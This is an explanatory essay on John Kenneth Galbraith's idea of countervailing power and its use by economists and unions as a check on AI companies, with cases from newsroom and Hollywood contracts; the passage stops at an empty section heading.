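# Galbraith's countervailing power as a check on AI companies

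## What did Galbraith mean by countervailing power?

Countervailing power is organised power that restrains a concentrated economic power and arises among those subject to it, usually its customers, suppliers or workers. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term in *American Capitalism* (1952), in which he tried to explain why the American economy was doing so well even though a few giant corporations dominated it.

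People now apply the idea to artificial intelligence because only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general models. The OECD calls the market for leading models highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it. But it also finds that the number of developers at the leading edge of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers stay there for only months. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson used Galbraith's language in *Power and Progress* (2023), and labor advocates use it to argue for a say over AI.

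### A check from across the market

*The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter that sets out the theory. It begins with economists' explanation of why firms do not exploit people more than they do, which was competition. A nineteenth-century textile manufacturer who overcharged lost customers to one who did not, and an employer who underpaid lost workers to one who paid the going rate. The check on a firm therefore always came from its own side of the market, from rival sellers or rival buyers. Galbraith thought this had stopped working in much of American industry. Where three or four firms shared a market, they tacitly avoided cutting prices, and newcomers found it hard to get in. He argued that economists who thought nothing restrained such firms any more had looked only for competition, and should have looked across the market at the firms' customers and suppliers.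 *John Kenneth Galbraith* (Meissner, 1953), a review of the book the chapter came from, noted the same gap, that economists studied both prices and power blocs such as unions and trade associations but had never fitted the blocs into the theory of prices.

A firm has market power when it can hold its prices above the competitive level, or its wages below it. This hurts the people who deal with the firm, which gives them a reason to organise for protection. The firm also earns extra profit, and they can take a share of it if they organise well enough to bargain. Galbraith therefore called countervailing power "self-generating", as economists had long said of competition, where a monopolist's profits attract rivals who erode them. The core of his theory is the claim that power on one side of a market causes power to develop on the other. Economists already had a term, bilateral monopoly, for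 a single seller facing a single buyer, but Galbraith rejected it because they treated the pairing as an accident.

His clearest case was steel. In the early 1920s the American steel industry worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Customers who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere or do without steel, but a steelworker usually could not move and had to have work. Galbraith held that the United Steelworkers arose more from the companies' power than from the talents of the union leaders John L. Lewis and Philip Murray, and that the union could then share in the companies' monopoly gains. The theory also predicts that unions will be weak where employers lack such power. Most American farmers had no power over their workers and no monopoly profit for a union to share, and farm unions hardly existed.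 California was the exception, with large farms that did have power over their workers, and organisers there kept trying to form unions.

Strong unions and strong corporations are less closely matched than Galbraith first suggested. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), an attack from the Trotskyist left, quotes the 1952 text as placing strong unions "only" where strong corporations serve the market. But coal mining and clothing had strong unions and many small, weak employers. Galbraith argued that unions there had taken over steadying prices because the employers could not. Vance replied, reasonably, that a union cannot share monopoly gains that do not exist. The chapter as reprinted in 2001 makes a milder claim, that the "strongest" unions face strong corporations.

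The other main case was the large retail chain, such as the grocer A&P or Sears. A big chain could give all its business to one supplier in return for a lower price. It could keep a manufacturer uncertain about the next order when the manufacturer had scheduled production around it. As a last resort, it could make the goods itself, as Galbraith noted Sears and the food chains had done extensively. According to Vance, Galbraith praised Sears for buying tires at 29 to 40 percent below the market price.

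### What the threat is worth, and to whom

Economists today would say that the chain has a better outside option, meaning a better alternative if it reaches no deal. Suppose a supplier makes a good for $6 and sells it to small shops for $10. Each shop spends another $2 on rent and staff and charges shoppers $12. A single shop has to accept the $10 price because its only alternative is to go without the good. Then a chain appears that is big enough to make the good itself for $7, so it has no reason to pay more than that. The supplier still earns something at any price above $6, and losing the chain would leave it with idle machines, so the price falls from $10 towards $7. Up to $3 of the $4 that the supplier used to earn on each unit moves to the chain.

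How much of that $3 reaches the shopper depends on the chain's competitors. The chain's full cost is now $9. If a second chain can get the same deal, the two will undercut each other until the shelf price is close to $9. If the only rivals are small shops that still pay $10, the chain can charge $11.90, win most of their customers and keep nearly all of the saving.

Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, lists several reasons why big buyers get discounts. They can threaten to make the good themselves. The supplier's alternatives also get worse as the buyer gets bigger, because if talks with a large customer fail, the supplier must sell a large quantity to other buyers, who will take it only at falling prices. Large orders also tempt suppliers to undercut each other. This last reason fits poorly with a theory in which buyers replace competition among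 sellers, because two studies that Snyder cites, of pharmaceuticals and of hospital services, found discounts for size only where suppliers competed. Galbraith partly recognized this, remarking in a footnote that a strong buyer gains from having several sellers to play off against each other.

Later evidence mostly favours Galbraith's critics on how much of the gain from countervailing power reaches shoppers. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a white paper for the American Antitrust Institute, cites theoretical work in which powerful retailers lower consumer prices only if retailing stays competitive. It also cites American health insurance, where concentrated insurers in some studies paid hospitals less while patients' premiums went up. Galbraith had first argued that retailers passed on their savings because of their cost structure. In a December 1953 paper, which Vance quotes,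 he said he suspected his critics were right that competition among retailers was the cause, and admitted he had been reluctant "to confess a reliance on competition". For shoppers, at least, countervailing power therefore depends on the competition it was meant to supersede.

### Where the check fails

Galbraith discussed the exceptions at length, and complained that critics used them to deny that countervailing power existed, as if finding one monopoly disproved the existence of competition.

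The opponents of a powerful firm need some capacity to organise, which American house-builders lacked. Thousands of small builders bought materials in small lots from suppliers with market power, and Galbraith doubted that ending every collusive practice among the builders would change the price of a house much. Farmers had tried harder to organise, but the cooperatives that sold their milk or livestock had two weaknesses. A cooperative had to be able to hold produce back but could not control how much its members produced, and farmers who stayed outside got the better price without holding back any produce of their own. Galbraith called these structural weaknesses fatal, in passages that Vance quotes. Cooperatives for buying fertilizer or fuel did much better because they could deny outsiders the savings.

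Some firms escape this check by avoiding strong buyers. The car and oil companies integrated their distribution through to the consumer, and other manufacturers sold through small dealers who depended on them. Galbraith conceded that a few market positions were too strong for even strong buyers to weaken.

Galbraith thought the most important limit on countervailing power was strong demand. A buyer's threat to leave works only if the seller would be worse off without the business. If other customers are queuing to pay the supplier $10 in the example above, the chain can still make the good for itself, but the supplier loses nothing. He pointed to the steel and cement industries, which had long quoted delivered prices under a system that kept firms from undercutting one another. When the courts abolished the system in April 1948, little changed, because both industries were straining to meet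 orders and no firm was tempted to cut prices.

Strong demand also changes what unions do. When demand is limited, an employer cannot easily pass a wage increase on to customers, so union and employer are fighting over a fixed sum, and Galbraith thought an occasional strike was a healthy sign. When demand presses on capacity, both do better by cooperating, because the employer can grant the raise and increase prices so that later buyers pay for it. Buyers who might have resisted cannot, because they too need the goods. In a passage Vance reproduces, Galbraith wrote that the whole structure of countervailing power "dissolves" under inflation. He finished the book after the Korean War had begun and expected inflation to be the more likely condition. Vance concluded that, by Galbraith's own forecast, the theory would fail to apply much of the time.

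### The state's part

"Self-generating" is therefore too strong a word for countervailing power, and it was never the whole theory. Galbraith called the market power that comes first "original power" and the power that arises in response to it "countervailing power". O'Connor explains in *Postwar Liberalism and "American Capitalism"* that Galbraith wanted government to strengthen countervailing power and then leave the two sides to deal with each other privately. Galbraith wrote that supporting countervailing power had become "perhaps the major domestic peacetime function of the federal government".

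Union history supports Galbraith's point here better than it supports the idea that countervailing power arises automatically. According to an essay published after his death in 2006 by IDEAs, a network of development economists, employers' opposition had stalled union coverage at about 15 percent of employment before the New Deal. Coverage rose to almost 35 percent after the labor laws of the 1930s. Workers had needed protection and stood to gain from organizing for decades, but now the law promoted unions.

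Commentators differ on whether the state can itself be a countervailing power. A review of Richard Parker's biography of Galbraith in The New York Review of Books lists government regulation as a countervailing force, alongside unions and big retailers. O'Connor reads Galbraith as giving government the job of securing the conditions in which others can bargain. This reading better fits the 1952 definition, which places countervailing power with customers and suppliers. But Galbraith also accepted a case for direct intervention where countervailing power was not fully working.

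Galbraith applied the distinction between original and countervailing power to antitrust policy. He objected to the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that limited the discounts large buyers could obtain, because it treated a chain bargaining down a powerful manufacturer no differently from the manufacturer. He also thought the government had been wrong to prosecute A&P. The two kinds of power are harder to tell apart than this suggests, because one company can hold both. Wal-Mart has countervailing power against a maker of packaged food, but original power over its own staff and small suppliers. In 2001 Galbraith named it as a modern example of a retailer that counters the big producer. In 2006 the IDEAs essay described big discount stores, Wal-Mart above all, as searching the world for the lowest price and forcing American manufacturers to cut pay or move abroad,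 and it called for organising Wal-Mart's workers.

### The critics of the 1950s

Hostile reactions came quickly, including Whitney's (1953) *Errors in the Concept of Countervailing Power*. In December 1953 the American Economic Association held a special session on the book, and Galbraith remembered hearing someone at lunch say that it was "time to hear them kill off Galbraith".

George Stigler, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the most damaging criticism. In the passages Vance quotes, he called countervailing power "a dogma, not a theory". He said economists had almost no theory of a few large sellers facing a few large buyers, and what they knew about one seller facing one buyer contradicted Galbraith. His main objection was that nobody had explained why two powerful sides should eliminate monopoly gains when they could simply divide them. In the invented example, the $3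 that ends up with the chain is its share of those gains. John Perry Miller, another speaker, thought Galbraith's catchy phrase covered several unlike situations. One answer, from Galbraith's chapter, is that the union and the retail chain both face a firm with market power and have the same two reasons to organise against it.

Stigler's question is still open, and the answer depends largely on how one models the bargaining. Alexander argues that monopolists at neighbouring stages of a supply chain will soon see that their interests align, charge the consumer a monopoly price and split the proceeds, without needing any agreement that the law could punish. Bizzarri (2025), in *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks*, is similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. In the model, firms can influence both the prices they pay and the prices they charge. A firm can extract more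 from its trading partners only by trading less, so each addition of market power cuts production, and buyer power raises the final price compared with a model in which firms take input prices as given. Many other models assume that the two sides reach an efficient deal within whatever limits they face, and in those models buyer power can do some good. Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, set out when the two kinds of power offset each other and when they make things worse, and offer a way to test which case the data fit. In one application, they examine whether unions countervail employers' power to hold wages down.

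Galbraith answered Stigler's line of attack by changing the standard. In the December 1953 paper he said he had not made clear whether he was defending countervailing power because it lowered prices or because it reduced social tension, and that he should have invited debate on the second ground. Americans thought order in the coalfields and an end to destitution in the sweatshops were well worth higher prices for coal and clothing. This is a better defense of unions than of retail chains, because social peace doesn't depend on the chains. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since social tension is much harder to measure than the price of tires. But even Alexander, who opposes countervailing power as a general antitrust principle, treats the legal exemption for unions as a deliberate choice to put workers' living standards ahead of competition in the labor market.

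Vance thought the talk of social harmony revealed the theory's purpose, which was to reassure people that the system was sound. The theory treated unions and large retailers as examples of the same thing, but Vance held that unions came out of class struggle, while the quarrel between Sears and a tire company was a dispute among capitalists. The objection has some merit even for readers who don't share Vance's Marxism, since a chain and its supplier are arguing about a margin, while a steelworker in 1920 was arguing about a seventy-two-hour week.

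### Galbraith's second thoughts

Fifteen years later, in *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith had largely dropped the idea. *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), a review by the Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband, summarizes his new view: unions were declining, corporations managed consumers' wants through advertising, and the state served the goals of the industrial system. The 500 largest industrial corporations held well over two-thirds of all manufacturing assets, and four corporations accounted for an estimated 22 percent of industrial research spending.

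Galbraith offered an internal check in place of an external one. He argued that power in the large corporation had passed from owners and top managers to the "technostructure", the wide group of engineers, planners and other specialists whose knowledge goes into its decisions. Miliband called this "unmitigated nonsense", arguing that experts work out how to carry out a policy, and may shape it in doing so, but the people at the top decide what it is. He also cited a *Fortune* survey in which an individual or a single family held controlling ownership in about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that owners had lost power. A friendlier review in The New York Review of Books accepted that experts were gaining influence but held that directors and a few senior officers still had the final say. The critics seem right on this point, because Galbraith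 had good evidence that companies depended on their specialists but very little that the specialists were in charge.

*Galbraith and Economic Power* (Pressman 2024) also follows Galbraith's search for a check on corporate power through his other major books, where government becomes the main one. Pressman credits him with seeing that power was unequally distributed when most economists preferred not to discuss it, but thinks he was too optimistic in believing that either the market economy or the public sector could counter the corporations. The biography's reviewer in The New York Review of Books criticized the 1952 book on similar grounds, saying it seemed to regard the rise of countervailing power as inevitable and so took the strength of unions and government oversight for granted.

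Yet Galbraith never gave up the idea for good. In a new introduction to the 1993 reissue of *American Capitalism*, he reasserted the core thesis, still using the trade union and the chain store as his examples. He was more guarded in his 2001 headnote to the chapter, where he said he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme", though he was plainly still pleased with its attack on established belief.

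## What do Acemoglu, Johnson and labor advocates take from the idea?

Galbraith used countervailing power to explain why an economy of giant firms was doing so well. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel-winning MIT economists, apply the idea to new technology to explain why it has so often done little for the people who work with it. In *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023), Johnson discussed their book *Power and Progress* and said past automation had come "with new tasks for people to do and sufficient countervailing power in society".

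Johnson did not mention Galbraith there. He and Acemoglu also leave Galbraith out of their summary of the book for the IMF's magazine, and Acemoglu does not mention him in a long interview about the book. These sources don't show whether the book itself credits him. In these accounts, they keep the phrase "countervailing power" and the general idea of organised opposition, but not Galbraith's theory of how bargaining moves prices.

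### The argument of *Power and Progress*

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) criticize the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. Productivity usually means average output per worker, but an employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more worker would add. Suppose a grocer's ten cashiers serve 1,000 customers a day. The grocer installs self-checkout kiosks and keeps four cashiers. Customers per cashier rise from 100 to 250, but a fifth cashier would now add almost nothing, so the grocer has no reason to hire one or to raise pay.

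Acemoglu and Johnson use kiosks as an example of "so-so automation", which replaces workers without cutting costs enough to create jobs elsewhere. More productive automation can create jobs. Henry Ford's factories were heavily automated, but they also needed new designers, machine operators and clerks, and mass-produced cars created work in oil, steel and retailing.

Acemoglu and Johnson think productivity gains have failed to reach workers for long stretches of history. British peasants were no richer in 1300 than in 1100, although better farming had paid for a wave of cathedrals. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu* (2023), Acemoglu says the first eighty or ninety years of the Industrial Revolution brought workers longer hours and little extra income. Wages later caught up. In *Live Long and Prosper* (2023), a review of their book, Loungani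 reports that British wages rose more than 120 percent between 1840 and 1900, while productivity rose 90 percent.

Acemoglu's explanation is that technology began to make workers more useful and that workers gained the power to claim a share of what they produced. That power came from the vote, unions, labor protections and better state institutions, so his list of countervailing powers is wider than Galbraith's unions and chain stores. He also thinks norms matter. Few Americans now object when a chief executive takes a $10 million bonus while laying off workers, but he thinks people would not have accepted this in 1950.

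Acemoglu explains the three decades after the Second World War in the same way. More than a dozen industrial countries grew by about 2 percent or more a year per head, and inequality fell in most of them. Even though factories were automating quickly, employers also had new kinds of jobs to fill, so they had to train people and pay enough to attract them, and unions could press for a share of the gains. Both conditions then weakened. Acemoglu dates the change to about 1980, although his article with Johnson puts the loss of balance some time after 1970. Loungani notes that 90 percent of American children born in 1940 grew up to earn more than their parents, compared with half of those born in 1984.

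On this view, AI has arrived at a bad time, when workers have little power to push for alternatives to automation. Acemoglu says a few companies and a small group of engineers control AI to an "unparalleled degree". Their main research goal is to match people at every cognitive task, which favours automation. The OECD's count of eight developers at the leading edge is hard to reconcile with "unparalleled", but Acemoglu is worried about who decides what AI is for, and workers would have no more say with eight companies pursuing the same goal than with two.

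### How well the history holds up

The best evidence on the union part of this story comes from *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu. They used Gallup polls going back to 1936 to compare union households with others. Union households had incomes about 11 to 22 percent (10 to 20 log points) higher than similar non-union households, and the premium held fairly steady while membership rose and fell. At mid-century, many union members were less educated or non-white workers. Much of the premium therefore went to households that would otherwise have earned less, and inequality fell.

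This supports the claim that unions helped to spread the postwar gains, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed which machines employers bought. Acemoglu relies on cases to support that second claim. When shipping containers came to the American West Coast, the longshoremen's union accepted the machinery and won a reorganisation of the work that brought more jobs and higher pay. The United Auto Workers sometimes got General Motors to pair automation with training and new job titles. Acemoglu concedes that both efforts met opposition inside the unions and depended on far-sighted leaders. He also concedes that his best examples are the Nordic countries and Germany, where elected works councils discuss new technology with management. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a mostly critical review, Gans found one of their comparisons compelling: companies in countries with stronger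 labor institutions made different choices about technology and still competed internationally.

### Where they part from Galbraith

Galbraith thought concentrated power tends to produce its own opposition. Acemoglu and Johnson think people have to build that opposition, and the history they describe supports them, because it took eighty or ninety years to appear, a long time for a force that is supposed to generate itself. They differ less in practice, since Galbraith also wanted government to help weak groups organise. Still, a follower of Galbraith would expect the power of AI companies to provoke organised resistance fairly soon, while on Acemoglu and Johnson's account workers could go without it for generations.

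They also want countervailing power to do more than win workers a share of monopoly profits, which is what Galbraith's steelworkers used their union for. Acemoglu warns that a union that only asks for higher wages gives the employer a reason to automate. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and the union has won $30. If a machine can do the same work for $25, the employer buys it and saves $5. The worker loses $10, and the work now uses $25 of machinery instead of $20 of labor. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A union that could bargain over the machine as well as the wage might settle at $24, which would leave both sides better off than the machine does. Galbraith paid little attention to the danger that successful bargaining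 could lead the employer to replace union members with machines.

In Galbraith's account, Sears used its power as a large buyer to restrain the tire companies, and shoppers stood to gain. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, think the corporate buyers of AI are part of the problem, because many want software that cuts labor costs or reduces their dependence on unions, and developers build what sells. A big employer may well bargain down the price of an AI system, which Galbraith would have counted as countervailing power, but the employees whose jobs it automates gain nothing from the discount.

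### From worker power to pro-worker AI

The 2026 paper, written with the labor economist David Autor, is about the kind of AI that companies should build. The authors call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three tools for aircraft maintenance. The first would guide untrained people through repairs, so airlines could stop paying for trained mechanics. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third would prepare them to service spacecraft, a field with few workers to displace.

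The paper sorts technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose | Ambiguous |
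| Task-creating | Ethernet and fiber optics | Rises | Yes |

Better tools can raise or lower workers' pay because they also affect the price of the work. If electricians can install cable twice as fast but customers want only a little more of it, the price may fall so far that electricians earn less. Only technologies that create new tasks pass the test without qualification. Such technologies have mattered a great deal in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

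The authors propose nine policy directions. The government would use its spending on health care and education to encourage pro-worker tools, hire more AI experts, fund research on how people and AI can work together, and run prize competitions among developers. It would tax hiring and software more equally, enforce antitrust law against the dominant firms, and give workers a voice. It would also protect people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and loosen licensing rules, such as those that bar nurse practitioners from work reserved for doctors.

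The spending proposal also relies on a large buyer, in this case the state. Public insurance programs paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. The government would use its size to get a different product, rather than the lower price that Galbraith's chain store sought. A 2009 law offers a partial precedent. Its payments and penalties raised the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about a tenth to nearly all within a decade. That shows public money can speed up the adoption of a technology, but it doesn't show whether officials can pick one that is good for workers.

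The authors give worker voice a single short paragraph. They see unions as one kind of civil society group that can explain what workers need and lobby for protective rules, such as limits on untested AI and on surveillance. They do not propose new bargaining rights. This is a smaller role than in *Power and Progress*, whose last chapter lists more than a dozen steps, including breaking up big technology companies, taxing digital advertising and giving people ownership rights over their data. Loungani reports that Acemoglu and Johnson singled out worker organization as the most important. By October 2026 Acemoglu was writing that the most important tool was a change of perspective, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). One of his aims was to create demand for pro-worker tools among corporations, which is very different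 from organizing against them.

### What labor advocates propose

Labor advocates have kept the focus on power. In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), an Economic Policy Institute brief produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders write that the labor market already favours the employers who are bringing in AI, and that workers need "countervailing power" in response. They want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill to strengthen the right to organise. It would fine employers for retaliating against organisers, stop them from permanently replacing strikers, and send a first contract to arbitration if the two sides cannot agree on one. These measures would leave an employer worse off if it refused a deal, which bargaining theory calls worsening its outside option.

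American unions would still face a problem of scale. The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs most private-sector unions, treats a single worksite as the normal bargaining unit. According to another Economic Policy Institute report, a union can ask several employers to negotiate together but cannot insist on it. Acemoglu thinks this arrangement sours relations from the start, because a business that gets rid of its union gains a cost advantage over its rivals. Managers therefore fight the union, and its leaders focus on wages at one site, with little chance to discuss technology.

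Sectoral bargaining is meant to remove that advantage. One or more unions negotiate a binding agreement with many employers, covering every workplace in the industry. Acemoglu's example is a single union for coffee-shop workers at Starbucks, Dunkin' Donuts and their competitors. If such an agreement required training before a shop introduced an AI scheduling system, no chain could save money by skipping the training. But coffee shops, like the coal mines and clothing makers of Galbraith's day, may have little monopoly profit to share. If so, a better deal for workers has to come from higher productivity or from customers.

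States cannot set up sectoral bargaining for most private-sector workers because the federal act preempts their laws. In a Roosevelt Institute brief, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Oakford (2026) wants Congress to lift preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) has written a model law for states. States could use it now for workers the federal act excludes, and more widely if the Supreme Court struck the act down.

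Oakford's other reform, the industry standards board, is already possible. On these boards, representatives of workers, employers and government set standards for a whole industry. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's fast food council as an example, and Minnesota has a board for nursing homes. Workers' influence on these public bodies doesn't rest on the threat of a strike, so the boards are closer to regulation than to Galbraith's bargaining across a market. AI would be a fairly new subject for them. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) says they have typically dealt with pay and basic conditions, and argues for widening their remit. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) covers an earlier stage, which is organising and funding worker and community groups so that they can take part where the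 key decisions are made.

The advocates sometimes promise more than these reforms could deliver. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* (2025) calls for worker power on a scale that can match companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. Poydock and Sanders refer more precisely to employers who deploy AI, the companies that the PRO Act and sectoral bargaining would mostly affect. An agreement for coffee shops would not make OpenAI bargain with workers, but it might influence OpenAI indirectly. If every chain had to follow the agreement, developers would have a reason to build tools that suit it. That would give workers something like Galbraith's large buyer, but so far it is only a possibility.

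### Can anyone steer a technology?

In July 2026 a group of economists including Acemoglu signed a statement urging action to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, replied that nobody can do this, because inventors don't know how businesses will use what they invent. James Watt could not have said in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that human radiologists would disappear, but hiring of radiologists then boomed. Smith thinks a panel of experts would end up rewarding and punishing inventions more or less at random, and complains that *Power and Progress* never explains who would do the steering. He also doubts that steering is needed, because employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about where they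 were before ChatGPT. Those rates are a fair answer to claims that AI has already destroyed jobs on a large scale, but a weaker answer to Acemoglu and Johnson, who are equally concerned with how employers and workers divide the gains.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target pro-worker technology "in the abstract", so they start with health care and education. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions, rather than experts, should set the direction of AI. That answers the complaint about legitimacy, but voters can't foresee the effects of an invention any better than a panel of experts can.

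Smith's objection has much less force against unions. The longshoremen bargained over cranes that were arriving at their own docks, so they did not have to predict what containers would do to world employment. But workers who bargain over a finished product can change how their employer uses it, while having little influence over what the developer builds next.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that the category makes sense. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make it less valuable. The 2026 paper therefore classifies expertise-leveling tools as ambiguous. But Gans points out that education levels expertise too, and nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. His objection is a good one because it shows that a technology can lower the premium on a skill while leaving most workers better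 off. He is less convincing when he says the paper barely identifies a market failure, since it describes several, including automation that is profitable only because it shifts income from workers to shareholders. He is right, though, that some of the paper's remedies, such as looser licensing, have no clear connection to these failures.

The paper's own examples support his doubts about identifying pro-worker AI. The US patent office began using an AI search tool in 2021, and almost 80 percent of examiners had tried one or more of its AI search features by June 2024. The paper still gives only a "tentative" yes on whether the tool is pro-worker, because that depends on whether examiners use the time saved for deeper analysis or just to process applications faster. A grant officer will struggle to classify a tool that hasn't been built yet if economists cannot firmly classify one after three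 years of use.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. If automation halves the labor needed for each unit but the lower price triples sales, employment rises by half. If sales barely move, the same software puts people out of work. This weakens the case for sorting AI systems into good and bad kinds, but giving workers bargaining power would still be useful in either situation.

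Gans had already disputed the book's premise about so-so automation in his 2023 review, citing programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as half with AI tools. The premise has become harder to defend as the models have improved. But he ended that review still worried about the uneven distribution of power, and he again agreed with Acemoglu only in part in the exchange of October 2026. Acemoglu suspects that training models to hit targets nobody can fully specify produces "distorted intelligence", and Gans interprets his remedy as confining AI to safe uses. Gans objects that such limits would leave experimentation in the hands of a few, which would conflict with the policy's aim of checking concentrated power. He accepts that people inside the AI labs choose the models' objectives and that everyone else has to live with their choices.

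## Can unions check the companies that build AI?

Galbraith's steelworkers bargained with the companies whose power they wanted to restrain. Most workers who worry about AI cannot do that, because their employers use AI but do not build it. The newspaper chain McClatchy, for example, has a summarization tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, unions at three of its papers have filed grievances against McClatchy. The unions have no contract with Anthropic, so they can affect it only through what McClatchy buys.

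### What unions have won from employers

Fifty-two other McClatchy journalists, at five papers in Washington and Idaho, already have limits on AI in their contract after negotiating for more than a year. They asked the company to rule out deepfakes, put an AI ethics policy in the contract and set rules for correcting AI's mistakes, but they did not ask for a ban, as CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reported in January. The company refused these requests and tried to weaken a sentence requiring human review of AI content. The journalists walked out for one day on May 26, and a new offer followed immediately, although Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) calls the strike's effect unclear.

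The new contract bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or to cut their pay or hours, and a person must review anything AI generates before publication. The company must also tell readers when it publishes such material, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). The journalists did less well on pay. The contract sets a minimum salary of $52,000, which several of them said was too little to live on in the region.

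The best test so far of whether such clauses can be enforced is at Politico. Its journalists' 2024 contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company brings in AI tools that would materially change their jobs or could lead to layoffs. Politico then launched two AI products without notice, one for live summaries of political events and one for subscriber reports. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favor in November 2025, by the union's account in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

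That is a strong remedy, but the ruling took fifteen months, which is a long time in AI. The arbitrator also relied partly on the tools' factual errors, writing that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival" human accuracy. Better models will weaken that argument, but the duty to give notice and bargain should last longer because it does not depend on how good the model is.

Hollywood's unions are much larger and have gone further. In 2023, after a strike, the screenwriters won a rule that AI cannot count as a writer. A studio therefore cannot hand someone an AI-generated script and pay only the rewrite fee, and it also cannot require a writer to use AI, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. But the deal left studios free to train AI systems on scripts they owned, as Fortune (2023) noted. The 2026 contract requires studios to notify the WGA if they license scripts to train a commercial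 AI system. The WGA can then ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers, but the clause gives it no veto.

This clause affects the companies that build AI more directly than the others do, because a studio that licenses scripts to them is one of their suppliers. If writers could refuse permission, they would have a little countervailing power in Galbraith's sense. But notice of a license doesn't help writers when a developer trains on scripts without one, which the Hollywood unions say has already happened. The unions therefore filed a court brief in October 2026 supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

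The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, worried instead about "synthetics", AI-generated performers who are not copies of any real person. Observers expected it to demand the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, which would make a production that used a synthetic pay into a union fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources said this was a nonstarter because the studios regarded synthetics as still hypothetical.

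The studios agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a term the agreement does not define. They must notify the union and bargain first. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The union's chief negotiator expects notice and bargaining to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That seems likely while synthetics are a novelty, but less so if they become cheap enough to justify the wait.

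*Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the votes cast favored the deal, on a turnout of about 19 percent. The studios had proposed a four-year term instead of the usual three, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Actors therefore cannot strike over synthetics until 2030, as *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* also notes.

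Few American workers could get these protections, because few belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026) puts membership at 10.0 percent of employees in 2025, half the rate in 1983, and at 5.9 percent in the private sector. Even if every private-sector union banned AI from replacing its members, AI companies could still sell to the employers of roughly 94 percent of private-sector workers. Membership is only 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and software. Anthropic expects much of its business to come from this kind of work. It based its estimate of a $40 trillion market on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*

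### Unions that gain from AI

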